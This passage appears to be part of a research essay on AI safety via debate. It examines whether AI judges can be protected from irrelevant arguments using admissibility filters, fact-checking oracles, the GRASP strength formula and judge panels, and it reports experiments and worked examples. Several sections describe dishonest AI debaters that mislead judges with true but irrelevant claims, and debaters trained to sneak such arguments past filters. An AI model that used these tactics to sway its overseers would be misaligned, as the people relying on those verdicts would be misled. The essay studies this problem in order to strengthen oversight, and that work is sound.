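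The post suggests that developers could use such rules to train debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or that a mediator could remove those arguments before the judge sees them. Experimenters have often told debaters to do the opposite. Carro and colleagues instructed theirs to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric," and Rahman and colleagues told theirs to use what they knew about the judge to their advantage.

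Screening out an argument may work better than telling an AI judge to ignore it. Inadmissible evidence still sways mock jurors after they are told to disregard it, and the models that Zahraei and colleagues tested gave high scores to assertions while acknowledging that the assertions lacked evidence. Screening would help most with judges like these models, which can recognise a bad argument but reward it anyway.

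The filter has to judge relevance itself, so if it is the same model as the judge, it will probably miss many of the same irrelevant arguments. It might do somewhat better by assessing one argument at a time, since the model that Dhole and colleagues tested detected irrelevant documents individually but missed them when it scored the whole set.

A filter also removes good arguments by mistake. Suppose 4 of the 20 arguments in a debate are irrelevant, and a filter removes 75% of the irrelevant ones and 10% of the relevant ones. On average it removes 3 irrelevant arguments and 1.6 relevant ones, so about a third of the arguments it removes are relevant. If one of them is the decisive argument, the honest debater could lose a debate they would have won without the filter. In training, debaters would also learn to get irrelevant arguments past the filter, just as they learn to get them past the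 judge.

Some rules are easier to apply because they don't require judging relevance. In their maths experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it. Liu and colleagues limited their debaters to the facts of the detective story and barred new evidence from the final speeches. Neither team tested the effect of its rule separately. The manipulations in the detective debates shifted verdicts despite the limit, which is unsurprising because a debater can also distract a judge with facts from the story.

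Court rules may not suit AI debates. A reply to *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* calls the idea "eminently sensible" but points out that evidence law is specialised for arguments about guilt or innocence. Some of its rules also serve other purposes, such as keeping conversations with lawyers private. The arguments that mislead models may also differ from those that mislead jurors. All six models that Shen and colleagues tested resisted personal attacks better than equivocation, and none of the specific rules listed in the post would exclude equivocation.

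### Checking the facts

A judge who doesn't know the subject could ask a trusted source whether the debaters' claims are true. In a small experiment with Llama models, a few such checks made the judges worse.

The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, then generated 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy relative to its rival's. Because the worlds were fictional, the judges couldn't already know the answers.

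Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and defended opposing answers, making three statements each. They debated every question three times, for 318 debates in total. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It couldn't read the description, but it could check whether the text supported a particular claim by querying an "oracle," another copy of the 70B model that had read it. The oracle answered "yes," "no" or "not addressed."

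The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% (39 debates) |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

Each judge's error rate was 7.5 percentage points higher with two checks than with none. The larger judge gave about 30 wrong verdicts instead of 6.

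The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without the oracle and wrong with it, and found two main causes:

- **The oracle undermined a true claim.** In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that an organisation had paid a penalty "without dispute." The text said that it had paid and didn't mention a dispute, but the oracle answered "no" instead of "not addressed." Errors of this kind, which hurt the honest debater, made up about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.
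- **The oracle confirmed an irrelevant claim.** The judge picked a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, learned that it was true, and wrongly concluded that this debater had the better argument. This accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes.

In the bridge example, a judge might ask the oracle whether the bridge has an even number of lamp posts on each side. The oracle confirms that it does, which makes the debater who mentioned the lamp posts look reliable. But the lamp posts are still irrelevant, and the oracle's answer is only weak evidence that the debater is honest, because a dishonest debater can also say true things that don't matter. Fact-checking could therefore encourage debaters to replace lies with true but irrelevant claims.

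The experiment probably makes fact-checking look worse than it is. The larger judge was already right 98% of the time without checks, so the oracle could barely improve its accuracy. With 20 checks, that judge made no mistakes, but a judge that was wrong 5% of the time would have about a 14% chance of getting all 39 debates right. Both judges are also weak by current standards, and the larger one was misled by irrelevant claims less often. The oracle's mistakes would be easier to fix than the judge's poor choice of what to check.

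Before checking a claim, a judge could ask which answer it would support if true, and skip the check if it would support neither. Rahman and colleagues tried to encourage relevant evidence differently. They had debaters tag evidence from the reference sources, and told them that judging would reward a clear connection between evidence and conclusion and penalise unverified evidence and repetition. But they didn't test whether these criteria made a difference.

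### Calculating strength from attacks

*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge only for small decisions. For every pair of arguments, the judge scores from 0 to 1 how strongly one attacks the other. A formula then calculates each argument's strength from these scores. An argument counts as defending another if it attacks one of the other's attackers; the judge doesn't score support.

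The strength of argument j is

sⱼ = (1 + β Σₖ Dₖⱼ sₖ) / (1 + α Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ sᵢ),

where Wᵢⱼ is how strongly argument i attacks j, and Dₖⱼ is how strongly k defends j. To get Dₖⱼ, multiply k's attack on each of j's attackers by that attacker's attack on j, and add up the results. In the main experiments, α is 1 and β is 0.6. Every argument starts with a strength of 1, and a program updates the strengths until they settle.

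Suppose a debate about the bridge contains three arguments:

- **A:** Inspectors passed the bridge in April, so it was safe.
- **B:** The inspectors never looked at the cables.
- **C:** The bridge has an even number of lamp posts on each side.

The debater defending the bridge makes arguments A and C, and the opponent makes argument B. Suppose the model gives B's attack on A a score of 0.8 and every other pair a score of 0. Nobody has attacked B or C, so both keep a strength of 1. A falls to 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.56. Deleting C, the argument about the lamp posts, wouldn't change the strength of A or B.

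But C still has a strength of 1, so it ties with B for first place and ranks above the inspection. The formula treats an unattacked argument as strong, even if nobody attacked it because it wasn't worth answering. GRASP ranks individual arguments, so anyone who wants a verdict has to combine their strengths. If they add up each side's strengths, the argument about the lamp posts raises the total for the bridge's defender from 0.56 to 1.56, and the opponent, with 1, loses. Counting only the arguments that bear on the answer would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which ones do.

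A mistaken link can also change the result. Suppose the model wrongly labels C as attacking B with a strength of 0.5. B falls to 1/1.5, or 0.67. C now also counts as defending A, with a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so A rises to (1 + 0.6 × 0.4)/(1 + 0.8 × 0.67), or 0.81.

| Argument | Strength with C unlinked | Strength with the mistaken link |
|---|---|---|
| A (inspection) | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| B (cables) | 1 | 0.67 |
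| C (lamp posts) | 1 | 1 |

The lamp posts have now helped the inspection overtake the objection about the cables.

In practice, models may link nearly all pairs of arguments. Misra and colleagues show the links that six models found in one debate of 20 arguments, and some models gave at least 95% of the pairs a score above 0. If each side made ten arguments, only 53% of the pairs were between opponents, so these models must also have found attacks between most arguments on the same side. Many of these scores may have been tiny, but they can still add up.

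The scoring instructions also don't distinguish irrelevance from support, since they call for a score of 0 when an argument is "supportive or unrelated."

### More agreement, but about what?

GRASP made models agree more. Misra and colleagues had six models judge 300 AI-written debates and compared their rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When the models ranked the arguments directly, the average τ was 0.34 for arguments written independently and 0.31 for arguments written in turn. With GRASP, it was about 0.62 for both. Explaining to the models what kind of strength to look for, without using GRASP's formula, raised τ slightly for the independent arguments but lowered it to 0.06 for those written in turn.

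But agreement doesn't show that the rankings are accurate, since ranking the arguments alphabetically would give a τ of 1. GRASP's scores also had little relation to what people found convincing. This is good if people were responding to rhetoric, but it doesn't show that GRASP rewards relevance.

One published example suggests that GRasP sometimes ranks an irrelevant argument highly. In a debate about giving young people's votes more weight, one argument was that blockchain technology could keep a weighted voting system secure. All six models ranked this among the top three of 40 arguments with GRASP, but between 17th and 39th when they ranked the arguments directly. Misra and colleagues present this as GRASP replacing disagreement with consensus. But secure technology is hardly a reason to give young people more say, so the models that ranked the argument near the bottom may have been right.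 Like the lamp posts, it may have done well with GRASP because other arguments had little reason to attack it.

To check the links, the researchers used 12 pages from a debate website where editors had paired each point with a counterpoint. Models gave these counterpoints an average attack score of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for other arguments on the page. They ranked the paired counterpoint among the five strongest attacks on a point 67% of the time, and first 23% of the time. Some of the other arguments may also have been good objections, so the models may have done better than these figures suggest. But every counterpoint was a direct reply to its point, so the check didn't test whether a model would correctly leave an irrelevant remark unlinked.

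Misra and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the links carry over into the rankings, and they recommend inspecting the links. A debate with 20 arguments has 380 possible attacks, so inspecting them would probably take a person several times as long as reading the debate.

### Recovering the links from a transcript

A model that understood how arguments affect each other might not need a formula. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have this understanding, using debates in which people had already marked which arguments attacked or supported others. They calculated a reference ranking with a formula called QuAD, which gives every argument a starting strength of 0.5. An attack from one argument of strength 0.5 lowers this to 0.25, and support from one equally strong raises it to 0.75.

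They then removed the links and asked four models, all now old, to rank the arguments from the transcript alone. On 19 short debates, the average correlation with the QuAD ranking was 0.11 with a simple prompt and 0.46 with a prompt that included three worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models also had to list the links, and their F1 rose from 0.31 without worked examples to 0.71 with three.

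The models did worse on the two longer acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men* than on the short third act. Their performance also depended on the order of the arguments. Shuffling them while keeping the links the same lowered Llama 3 70B's correlation on the short debates from 0.45 to 0.34, even with the best prompt. The QuAD ranking doesn't depend on order, although a person would also find a shuffled debate harder to follow.

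These debates can't show whether models recognise unlinked arguments, because they contain none. The 22 short debates in the full dataset contain 282 arguments and 260 links, and no argument links to more than one other. None of the links form a loop, so every argument except one main claim per debate must link to another. A model could therefore do well by assuming that every argument is relevant, but it would miss irrelevant arguments elsewhere.

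### Panels of judges

If three judges are each wrong on 20% of questions, a majority vote is wrong on only 10.4% when their errors are independent, but still on 20% when they are all wrong on the same questions. A panel can also strengthen a bias that its members share. If an irrelevant argument fools each judge 60% of the time, independently, it fools the majority 65% of the time.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared voting and discussion in panels of AI judges. The study used 650 questions with six answers each, and measured how often the verdict on a pair of answers changed when their order was swapped. In the harder version, one model wrote all six answers, so they were closer in quality.

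The voting panels combined three different models. The discussion panels used ChatEval, a method in which three copies of the same model take the roles of critic, psychologist and scientist and discuss the answers before deciding.

| Judges | Inconsistent verdicts, easier | Inconsistent verdicts, harder |
|---|---|---|
| Best member of the stronger panel | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Stronger panel, voting | 6.7% | 24.5% |
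| Best member of the weaker panel | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Weaker panel, voting | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 4B alone | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, discussion | 33.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 30B alone | 18.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, discussion | 26.1% | 51.8% |

Voting helped slightly, but discussion made three of the four results worse. The exception is probably due to a poor baseline, since the judges working alone in the last four rows appear to have given verdicts without explaining them. In another test, a single Qwen3 30B judge that explained its verdicts was inconsistent in only 41.3% of the harder comparisons, which is better than the discussion did.

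Feng and colleagues describe how one discussion went wrong. The judges were comparing two answers about tektites, glassy objects formed by meteorite impacts. Alice, the critic, claimed that there was no evidence linking tektites to the Chicxulub impact and that the answer mentioning this link was "factually flawed." The link is well established, but Bob, the psychologist, agreed with her and added that the other answer was clearer and easier to relate to. Carol, the scientist, also agreed, and the panel picked the wrong answer.

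Alice's claim was false rather than irrelevant, but an irrelevant objection could spread in the same way. Bob's point about clarity, for example, gave no reason to believe Alice, yet it made the case against the correct answer look stronger. Once Bob and Carol had agreed, this may have looked like independent confirmation. Similarly, in Carro and colleagues' panels of identical models, judges in the minority often gave up correct answers. In another of the ChatEval discussions, the judges mostly repeated themselves, and Bob once said he agreed with Bob. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often discussions fail for these reasons.

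A judge's consistency may still help developers predict how well it resists irrelevance. Across 13 models, inconsistency correlated at 0.80 with the error rate on LLMBar's harder pairs, many of which include a polished answer to the wrong question. But this may only mean that better models are both more consistent and more accurate, so making a particular judge more consistent by adding it to a panel might not make it better at rejecting irrelevant answers.

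Feng and colleagues also had judges write criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. This might address irrelevance more directly than voting does, because a remark that meets none of the criteria should get no credit. But that depends on how strictly the judge applies the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges also had written criteria, and they sometimes gave credit to answers that were merely on the right topic.
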